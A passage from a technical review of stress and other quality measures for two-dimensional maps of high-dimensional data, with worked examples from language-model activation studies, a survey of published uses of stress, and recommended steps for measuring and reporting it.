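Machado and colleagues never targeted stress, so their experiments don't show that it is hard to manipulate. In *Same Quality Metrics, Different Graph Drawings*, van Wageningen and Mchedlidze (2025) did target it, using drawings of five networks with 105 to 307 nodes. They gradually changed each drawing into each of six other shapes, including a cross, a circle and a dinosaur. Their program moved a few nodes at a time by small random amounts. It accepted a move only if the chosen score stayed close to its starting value, and it favored moves that brought the drawing closer to the target shape. For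 stress, which they calculated from relative errors after correcting for size, they allowed a change of up to 0.0025.

Of the four measures tested, stress was the hardest to keep nearly constant while changing a drawing into a misleading shape. The program could draw one tree-like network as all six shapes almost perfectly while holding the number of line crossings or the evenness of the line lengths nearly constant, but not while holding stress nearly constant. Still, some recognizable false shapes appeared at almost unchanged stress, which surprised the researchers. A mesh was the hardest network to reshape, probably because it fits well on a flat page and so its drawing had low stress to begin with, which would leave little room for change.

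A map with lower stress can still show structure that is not in the data, even when nobody intends to deceive. *Mind the Gaps* (Ros, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) compared two maps of 3,250 points from a dataset with 700 dimensions. One method left round holes in the map that do not exist in the data, and an improved version of the method mostly avoided them. The map with the holes had the lower stress, 0.256 against 0.271, and trustworthiness was almost the same for both.

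Their other example starts from 3,000 points scattered at random over a square that is almost perfectly flat. PCA reproduces the square, but t-SNE breaks it into clumps with gaps between them. The t-SNE map has a stress of only 0.020 and a trustworthiness of 0.9999. Ros and colleagues do not give their formula for stress. If it omits the square root, the stress under the usual formula would be 0.14. Either way, most distances are nearly right, because a narrow gap barely changes the distance between dots that are far apart. However, a viewer sees the gap as a boundary between groups.

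To detect false gaps, Ros and colleagues join the dots into triangles and compare each triangle's area on the map with the area between the same three points in the original space. They colour the triangles by how much the map has stretched or compressed them. The average distortion, which they call the warping index, is 0.776 for the t-SNE map of the square and 0.001 for the PCA map. For the data with 700 dimensions, it is 0.957 with the holes and 0.897 without them. The index ranks those two maps correctly, but both values are so close to the maximum of 1 that the coloured triangles are more informative than the index.

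### Smooth curves from random data

A map can also be accurate and still suggest a false explanation. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) examines a common way of plotting how a network's weights change during training. Researchers record the weights at many moments, apply PCA and plot the first two components. The result is often a smooth curve, which looks as if the weights followed a definite route.

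Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein showed that a random walk gives much the same picture. In such a walk, each position is the previous one plus a random step that has nothing to do with the earlier steps. If the walk is long and the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the share of the variance explained by component k is

6 / (π²k²)

The first component explains 61% of the walk's variance and the second 15%, or 76% together, although the paper rounds this to about 80%. At step t of n, the position along component k is proportional to cos(πkt/n)/k. The first component therefore completes half an oscillation during the walk and the second a whole one. Plotting one against the other gives a parabola, which looks like an arch. An experiment with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely.

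The arch shows the walk without badly distorting it. In so many dimensions, random steps are nearly at right angles to one another, so the distance between two positions grows with the square root of the number of steps between them. The formulas imply that the arch has a normalized stress of 0.20 and a scale-normalized stress of 0.17, far below the 0.42 of the best flat map of many equidistant points. The map correctly shows which positions come early and which come late. But the PCA map of any such walk turns round in the middle, so it would be a mistake to look for a reason why this walk turned.

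Readers can make the same mistake with maps of activations across layers. Each layer adds its output to the activation, so even if these outputs were unrelated random vectors of similar length, PCA would produce a smooth curve from the first layer to the last. The progression from early to late layers that Ning and colleagues saw is therefore weak evidence about how a model processes text. A useful comparison would be a simulated random walk with the same number of steps and the same step lengths.

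Arches also appear when data have a natural order but the distance measure levels off. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) maps 401 members of the United States House of Representatives by how often they voted differently in 669 votes in 2005. Because large differences are less meaningful than small ones, the paper converts each difference x to 1 − exp(−x), which hardly changes small values but compresses large ones. Classical MDS then places the members on two horseshoe-shaped curves, one for each party.

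Three points show why the curve bends. Suppose they lie on a line at 0, 0.5 and 1. After the conversion, each neighbouring pair is 0.39 apart and the outer pair is 0.63 apart. The outer distance is now shorter than the two inner ones combined, so the points form a triangle instead of a line, and a map that shows this triangle exactly has zero stress. The bend comes from the conversion, not from a second political dimension. Distances based on angles or on a model's predictions also have an upper limit, so they can bend an ordered set of activations in the same way.

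This problem has misled people in other fields. In *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) explain that populations living near each other tend to be genetically similar, and that this alone produces wave-like patterns in PCA maps. These patterns make real migrations harder to detect. In *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn of a similar problem in neuroscience.

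The order of points along an arch usually reflects a real order in the data. Diaconis and colleagues prove that, in their model of voting, position along the curve follows the underlying political order, although in the actual voting data the most extreme members lie slightly inside the tips. An arch can therefore support a claim about order, but a claim about its curvature needs separate evidence.

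### A correct circle with high stress

The opposite inference, that high stress makes a map useless, is no safer. Suppose the activations for the seven days of the week lie evenly round a circle of radius 1 in calendar order. Each day also has a component of its own, with a squared length of 10, at right angles to the circle and to the components of the other days. These private components add 20 to every squared distance:

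d² = e² + 20

A map that shows only the plane of the circle has distances of 0.87, 1.56 and 1.95 between days that are one, two and three days apart. The original distances are 4.56, 4.74 and 4.88. Their order is the same, but their proportions are very different.

| Measure | Value for the map of the circle |
|---|---|
| Explained variance | 10% |
| Normalized stress | 0.69 |
| Scale-normalized stress | 0.27 |
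| Scale-normalized stress after shuffling the days | about 0.29 |
| Non-metric stress | 0 |
| Rank correlation | 1 |

On this map, Thursday is more than twice as far from Monday as Tuesday is, but in the original space it is only 7% farther. A viewer can correctly conclude from the map that the days lie in calendar order, but would be badly wrong to rely on its proportions. Stress is nearly the same for this map as for one with the days in random positions. Non-metric stress distinguishes the two maps because it ignores the constant that the private components add.

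PCA would find this circle on its own, even though the private components hold most of the variance. Their variance is equal in six directions, and the circle adds a little to two of them, so those two come first. In real activations, many other things vary as well, so a researcher may have to search for the right plane. That search is risky with so few points, because if seven activations span six dimensions, some linear formula will place them at any seven positions on a page, including a perfect circle in alphabetical order. A circle that appears without such fitting, or that also holds for new text, is much better evidence.

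Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found real circles without specifying them in advance. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large collection. They grouped similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and applied PCA to the result. One group in GPT-2 showed the days of the week in a circle, and others showed months and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B they found circles for days and months. These plots leave out nearly everything else in the activations, so their stress measured against the full activations would probably be high.

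In ordinary text, the other content in the activations can hide the arrangement of the weekdays. Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts of 16 tokens from web pages, each ending in the name of a day. Even in the plane of the weekday circle, the activations for any one day had a spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 times the radius apart. They then replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions from each version. This reduced the spread to 0.23 and left seven separate clusters, so the earlier words had mostly moved all seven days together without changing their arrangement.

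A pattern that is missing from a map may still exist in the activations. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) look for the cause of missing clusters in the links between points that t-SNE and UMAP set up before drawing the map. For each point, they use known labels to calculate what share of its links, weighted by strength, leads to points with the same label, and how many points with that label the links reach. If the links mix the labels, a map drawn from them is unlikely to separate the groups. If both measures are high, the clusters were probably lost in the drawing step.

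### Changing the activation

Stress is calculated from recorded activations, so it can't show whether later layers use a pattern in them. To find out, researchers change the activations while the model is running and check whether its answer changes.

Engels and colleagues did this with questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 possible questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The test had four steps:

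1. Reduce the activations at the day's token to their first five principal components, and fit a linear formula that places the days round a circle.
2. Choose a different day and find its position on the circle.
3. Move the activation to that position, and set everything outside the plane of the circle to its average over all the questions.
4. Let the model continue, and check whether its answer shifts to the one that is correct for the new day.

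In early layers, changing only the position on the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a question that named the other day. The model could therefore identify the day from that position alone. When Engels and colleagues tried positions inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. Changing the position stopped working in later layers because the model copies the day to the last token of the question between layers 15 and 17. So if a change has no effect, it may have been made too late or in the wrong place.

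Such a test is necessary because a map of GPT-2's activations could have the same stress as a map of Mistral's, even though only Mistral can do the task. GPT-2 also has circles for days and months, but it correctly answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days and 10 of the 144 about months, about what guessing would give.

A successful test still leaves open how the model uses the pattern. *Arithmetic in the Wild* gives two kinds of evidence that Llama-3.1-8B adds two days by ordinary addition, not by turning two-sevenths of the way round the circle. First, the model combines the starting value and the number to be added at layer 18, on the last token, but no circle for the answer was reliably visible there until layers 22 to 25. Second, copying the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer February, the month that 14 corresponds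 to. Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an addition problem, tended to produce 14. These findings agree with the results of Engels and colleagues if the model uses the circle to identify the day or month named in the question, then uses ordinary addition to work out the answer.

The layer at which the activation is changed also matters. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* describes moving an activation in Llama 3.1 8B along a curve fitted through the seven days. The predicted day changed smoothly from one to the next, whereas moving in a straight line between two days made the prediction jump between days that are not neighbours. This seems to support a continuous circle, but the change was made at layer 28, close to the output, where a shift in the activation translates almost directly into a shift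 in token scores. When Gupta and colleagues made the same kind of change at layer 2, the output moved in steps, hardly changing near each day and changing quickly in between.

Gupta and colleagues also tested a pattern that is visible on the map but had no detectable use. In activations from Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" on a given day moves the dot towards the previous day and "very late" moves it towards the next, which they took as a sign that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues found the same small shifts, then gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for the day halfway towards a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size outside the circle, in the direction that separates late times from early ones, moved the prediction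 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Even a map that showed the small shifts perfectly would therefore have misled a reader about where the model represents the time of day.

One weakness of these tests, which maps don't share, is that they can create activations the model never produces by itself. Gupta and colleagues had to interpolate between the days, so the steps they observed may partly reflect how a model reacts to unfamiliar activations. They regard such a reaction as evidence that the stretches between the days are not part of the representation, but acknowledge that researchers don't yet fully understand what makes a region of activation space sensitive to small changes. The scores of the weekday names also account for a good part of the step pattern, although a weaker version remained after Gupta and colleagues excluded those names from the output.

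## Stress in published studies of model representations

Thirteen studies from 2019 to 2026 that map high-dimensional data or compare learned representations give a rough idea of how researchers use stress. Eight use some form of it, but none reports it for a two-dimensional map of a language model's activations. These eight compare two sets of activations, test activations against a hypothesized shape, compare whole models, or map other kinds of data.

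### Emotions in three language models

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, asked whether a language model represents an emotion in the same way across different kinds of text. They studied LLaMA 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral. For LLaMA and OLMo, they tested both base models, trained only to predict text, and instruct models, trained further to follow instructions. Their reference set contained neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions. They compared it with eight collections of human-written text, including Reddit comments, news headlines, Hindi short stories and German plays. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each text.

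Stress here measures how far the distances within a human-written collection differ from those within the reference set, after matching texts by emotion. The activations in both sets have thousands of coordinates, and the main results compare them without reducing the number of dimensions. Reichman and colleagues also repeated the comparison after projecting the activations onto 50 directions taken from the reference set. In the table, the number after ± is the spread they report around each average.

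| Model | English | Other languages | All collections | All, in 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 base | 0.15 ± 0.14 | 0.18 ± 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| LLaMA 3.1 instruct | 0.22 ± 0.11 | 0.22 ± 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| OLMo 2 base | 0.59 ± 0.85 | 0.61 ± 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| OLMo 2 instruct | 0.32 ± 0.32 | 0.43 ± 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Ministral | 0.21 ± 0.27 | 0.24 ± 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

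Stress can't be negative, so a spread larger than the average means a few very high values raise the average. The averages for OLMo 2 base therefore don't describe a typical case. Some passages in the paper also report higher stress for OLMo 2 instruct than for the base version, but the tables show the opposite.

Reichman and colleagues call their measure Stress-2, but it is normalized stress without the square root. Kruskal's Stress-2 takes the root and divides by how much the map distances vary. Leaving out the root makes the values look lower and the models look further apart. Reichman and colleagues report the version with the root separately, as Stress-1. On that measure, OLMo 2 base has 0.67 and LLaMA 3.1 base has 0.38, so OLMo's value is less than twice as high, compared with three and a half times as high without the root.

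They argue that Kruskal's thresholds were meant for low-dimensional maps and don't directly apply to spaces with thousands of dimensions, so they use stress only to compare models with one another. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show what value unrelated activations would get. If two unrelated sets of distances have the same average, and the distances in each vary by about 28% around it, their formula gives 0.15, the lowest value in the table. Kruskal's Stress-2 would give 1.41 for the same two sets. Matched texts share an emotion but may have nothing else in common, so a comparison with shuffled texts would have been useful.

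The paper's closest equivalent to a baseline is a set of school mathematics problems, which Reichman and colleagues expected to fit the emotional reference set badly. In LLaMA 3.1 instruct, the stress was 0.28 for these problems and averaged 0.22 for the emotional texts. But it was 0.29 for the German plays and 0.36 for the news headlines, so by stress alone, mathematics matched the emotional sentences better than either of them did. A second measure, the average ratio between matched distances, separated the mathematics much more clearly, at 29 instead of about 1. However, this average can become very large if a few of the distances it divides by are close to zero.

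The stress formula does not correct for differences in size, which explain part of these results. Distances between headlines averaged 0.52 of the distances in the reference set. If every distance had shrunk by that factor, the stress would be 0.23 even though the shape was unchanged. Size also explains part of the increase in stress in the 50-dimensional comparison. The table by Reichman and colleagues shows the largest increase for LLaMA 3.1 base, from 0.17 to 0.35, although they describe the increase as most pronounced for OLMo 2. In LLaMA 3.1 base, the average distance ratio fell from 0.97 to 0.60, and a uniform reduction to 0.60 would by itself produce a stress of 0.16.

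Despite the high stress, Reichman and colleagues could control which emotion a model named by training a small network to shift its activations. For English text, this raised the rate of naming the chosen emotion from 11% to 91% in OLMo 2 and from 9% to 83% in LLaMA 3.1. The average directions for each emotion were also similar in the reference set and the human-written texts, with cosine similarities between 0.83 and 0.94. The researchers therefore claim only that the models organize emotions along consistent directions, not that they preserve exact distances. Their only two-dimensional map of emotions, made with t-SNE, is offered as a qualitative picture, and none of their stress values applies to it.

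### Testing a shape against activations

Stress can also test a guess about how activations are arranged. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) starts with a shape, such as a circle for the days of the year. It uses classical MDS to turn the distances on that shape into target positions, then fits a linear formula that moves each activation as close as possible to its target. Finally, it applies the formula to activations not used in the fitting and calculates the stress between the resulting distances and those on the target shape.

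The test needs new activations because, with at most 500 activations and thousands of coordinates, a linear formula can usually arrange the activations used for fitting in almost any shape, just as it can with seven weekdays. Tiblias and colleagues also repeated the test after shuffling the dates among the activations. They compute stress without the square root and report its negative logarithm. Their values for dates on a circle, converted back to stress with the square root, are as follows.

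| Instruct model | Real dates | Shuffled dates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.31 | 0.67 |

The gap between the columns is good evidence that the activations contain information about dates, but weaker evidence that the dates are arranged in a circle. In the base version of Gemma-2-2B, stress was 0.245 for the circle and 0.254 for a semicircle, although the circle places late December next to early January and the semicircle places them as far apart as possible. Tiblias and colleagues refitted the shapes to 500 random resamples of the data, and the circle consistently had lower stress, but by small margins.

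Some shapes also produce stress regardless of the model. One of the seven shapes tested is a ring on which distance is the number of steps. Four seasons on this ring should be 1 apart if they are neighbours and 2 apart if they are opposite, which is impossible with straight-line distances. The target positions that classical MDS produces for them already have a stress of 0.24. All seven models in the resampling test scored between 0.22 and 0.24 on this shape, so these scores reflect the target more than the models.

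The fitted directions affect the models' answers. Adding noise to as few as two of them in the first layer reduced accuracy, while adding it to fewer than 100 randomly chosen directions had no detectable effect. But low stress did not reliably indicate that a model could answer the questions. Lower stress went with higher accuracy among three Llama models that performed better than chance (rank correlation 0.51), but the correlation was −0.03 across the three models in the main analysis.

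### Maps of stimuli and maps of models

Neuroscientists used MDS to draw maps of representations well before large language models existed. In representational similarity analysis, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini introduced in 2008, researchers measure how a brain region or a computer model responds to various stimuli. They tabulate the dissimilarity between each pair of responses and correlate the tables of different brains or models. They often illustrate a table with an MDS map, but the correlation uses the full table, so it doesn't depend on how well the map fits the table.

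Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) show in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* that a map can lose information even with more than two dimensions. They had models that process images and text rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs. For other image networks, they used straight-line distances between activations. They made non-metric MDS maps, measured their fit with Kruskal's Stress-1, and focused on eight dimensions to match an earlier map of human judgments.

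When GPT-4o's eight-dimensional map was aligned with the human one, the positions for red and green hues had a correlation of only 0.32. With ten dimensions, the correlation rose to 0.80. The model's ratings therefore contained information about hue that did not fit into eight dimensions along with everything else. A researcher with only the eight-dimensional map could have concluded that the model largely ignored the difference between red and green.

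Other researchers represent an entire neural network as one dot. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, recorded 151,407 snapshots of image classifiers during training and measured distance by how much their predictions differed. Three dimensions gave an "explained stress" of 76%, and 84% for a smaller set of networks trained on ImageNet, a larger image collection. Despite the name, a higher value is better:

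explained stress = 1 − √( Σ λ² over the omitted dimensions / Σ λ² over all dimensions )

In ordinary PCA, λ would be the variance along a component. Squaring it gives the strongest components extra influence. Suppose three components have a variance of 1 each and a hundred others have 0.05 each. The first three explain 38% of the variance but 72% of the stress by this formula. An explained stress of 76% therefore doesn't mean that the picture keeps three quarters of the variance, and it can't be converted into Kruskal's measure.

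Mao and colleagues computed their results from the full table of distances rather than from the map. *A picture of the space of typical learnable tasks* (2022) uses the same mapping method and reports about 80% for 2,430 ImageNet models. It also computes its results from the full table of distances and uses its maps only for intuition.

### A language model that adjusts maps

t-SNE and UMAP have many settings, and people usually adjust them by trial and error. Susam and Mu (2026), in *Explainable Iterative Data Visualization Refinement via an LLM Agent*, gave this job to a language model. Their system, AutoTuneVis, draws a map and sends the model the picture along with stress, the rank correlation, trustworthiness and several other scores. The model describes the map's faults and recommends new settings, and the cycle repeats up to ten times. Susam and Mu tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and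 Claude Opus 4.5 on two datasets of human kidney cells, not on activations.

In one example, the first t-SNE map had a trustworthiness of 0.995 but a stress of 0.59 and a rank correlation of 0.56. GPT-5.2 raised the perplexity from 30 to 80, along with several other settings, and the quality score it gave the map rose from 6.8 to 8.9 out of 10. In nearly all runs, changes that improved stress and the rank correlation worsened trustworthiness and the separation between cell types. In one run with Gemini, the map with the lowest stress, 0.32, barely separated the cell types (silhouette score 0.013).

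A model's ratings of its own changes could be too high, so two other tests are more informative. The first compared AutoTuneVis with a random search over settings, using a weighted combination of the scores. Each scored higher in three of six comparisons, by about half a point at most. AutoTuneVis tried 5.2 maps on average, and the random search tried ten. In the second test, four experts ranked maps from 1 (best) without knowing how each was made. AutoTuneVis averaged 1.65, the default settings 1.79 and random search 2.33. The advantage over the defaults came entirely from t-SNE. For UMAP and PaCMAP, a related method, the experts slightly preferred the default maps.

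Susam and Mu correct the stress in these scores for size in an unusual way. They take each set of distances, subtract the smallest and divide by the range, so that both sets run from 0 to 1. This also removes differences other than size, so the earlier example of a line drawn as a triangle would have a stress of zero, because distances of 1, 2 and 3 and distances of 2, 3 and 4 both become 0, 0.5 and 1. The stress values from AutoTuneVis therefore can't be compared with the lower limits and random baselines for scale-normalized stress.

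### What other studies report

*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026), one of the most complete reports, compares 20 language editions of Wikipedia. It describes each edition by its differences from the others, maps the results with classical MDS, and reports normalized stress and the share of variance in two dimensions. It also redraws the map from resampled data and correlates the new map distances with the original ones to test whether the arrangement would hold for a different sample. *Odor Maps from the LLM-derived similarity scores* (2026) plots stress against the number of dimensions, which shows how much accuracy is lost in a two-dimensional map.

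The other five studies use different evidence. Heimerl, Kralj and colleagues (2019), in *embComp*, reject single values such as stress as a "gross oversimplification" and instead count shared neighbours for each point. They compared two methods of turning a network of 5,402 researchers into vectors. Many researchers kept 9 to 15 of their 15 nearest neighbours from one method to the other, but some kept no more than two, and these had published very little. An average over all pairs would not have shown where the two methods disagreed.

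*Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) presents an MDS map and reports a correlation of 0.74 between similarities computed from a model's vectors and those from human answers. The correlation supports the table of similarities behind the map but doesn't measure how faithfully the map shows them. *Deep Language Geometry* (2025) made t-SNE and UMAP maps of languages but used trees for its main figures. These trees connect all the points using the shortest possible total length, so each link represents a distance in the original table.

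The remaining two papers map very few points. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) maps ten items in two dimensions for each model and for human ratings, then rotates and resizes the maps to compare their shapes. This comparison can miss differences lost in the reduction to two dimensions. *Under Pressure* (2026) uses PCA to map seven emotional conditions in Qwen 3.5 and calls the result exploratory.

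### How to measure and report stress

None of these studies provides a complete model for scoring a flat map of activations, but the necessary steps are simple:

1. **Choose the activations and the distance before drawing a map.** Record the model, layer, token position and any averaging. Choosing after seeing several maps favours whichever looks most convincing.
2. **Check for very long activations.** Remove them or map them separately, and record how many there were, because a single one can account for most of the sum.
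3. **Draw the map from all the remaining activations, then sample pairs for scoring.** This saves time, since 10,000 points make 49,995,000 pairs. A random sample of 100,000 pairs will typically estimate a stress of 0.4 to within about 0.002. Choose the pairs independently. Taking every pair among 450 points gives about as many distances but a less precise estimate, because the same few points appear again and again.
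4. **Calculate scale-normalized stress.** It needs only the sums of d², e² and d × e, and it prevents the map's size from affecting the result. If the claim concerns particular groups or points, calculate it for those pairs as well, since they may contribute little to the total.
5. **Add a random baseline.** The formula √(1 − A × B) gives the stress after shuffling the dots and uses the same sampled pairs. Without it, a reader can't tell whether 0.42 is better than chance. For a claim about clusters or a ring, also map data with the positions shuffled within each principal component, because unequal variances alone can lower stress.
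6. **Add a neighbourhood measure.** Stress hardly registers the shortest distances. For 1,000 randomly chosen points, find the ten nearest neighbours among all 10,000 points, both in the original space and on the map, and report the share that match. The sampled pairs can't be used here because they omit most neighbours.
7. **Repeat the mapping with at least ten random starts and with new texts.** Different starts show how much the method varies, and new texts show whether the pattern depends on the original sample. If someone used the scores to choose the settings, only the new texts give a fair test.
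8. **Report every choice and the range of results.** Print the stress formula, including whether it takes the root, because researchers use the same names for different formulas.

A caption can hold all of this, as in this example with invented numbers: "This UMAP map shows layer 16 activations at the last token for 4,996 nouns, compared by straight-line distance. We removed four very long activations. Scale-normalized stress was 0.40 to 0.42 over ten random starts (100,000 pairs), compared with 0.47 after shuffling the dots. The map kept 12% of the nouns' ten nearest neighbours; chance is 0.2%. New sentences gave similar results."
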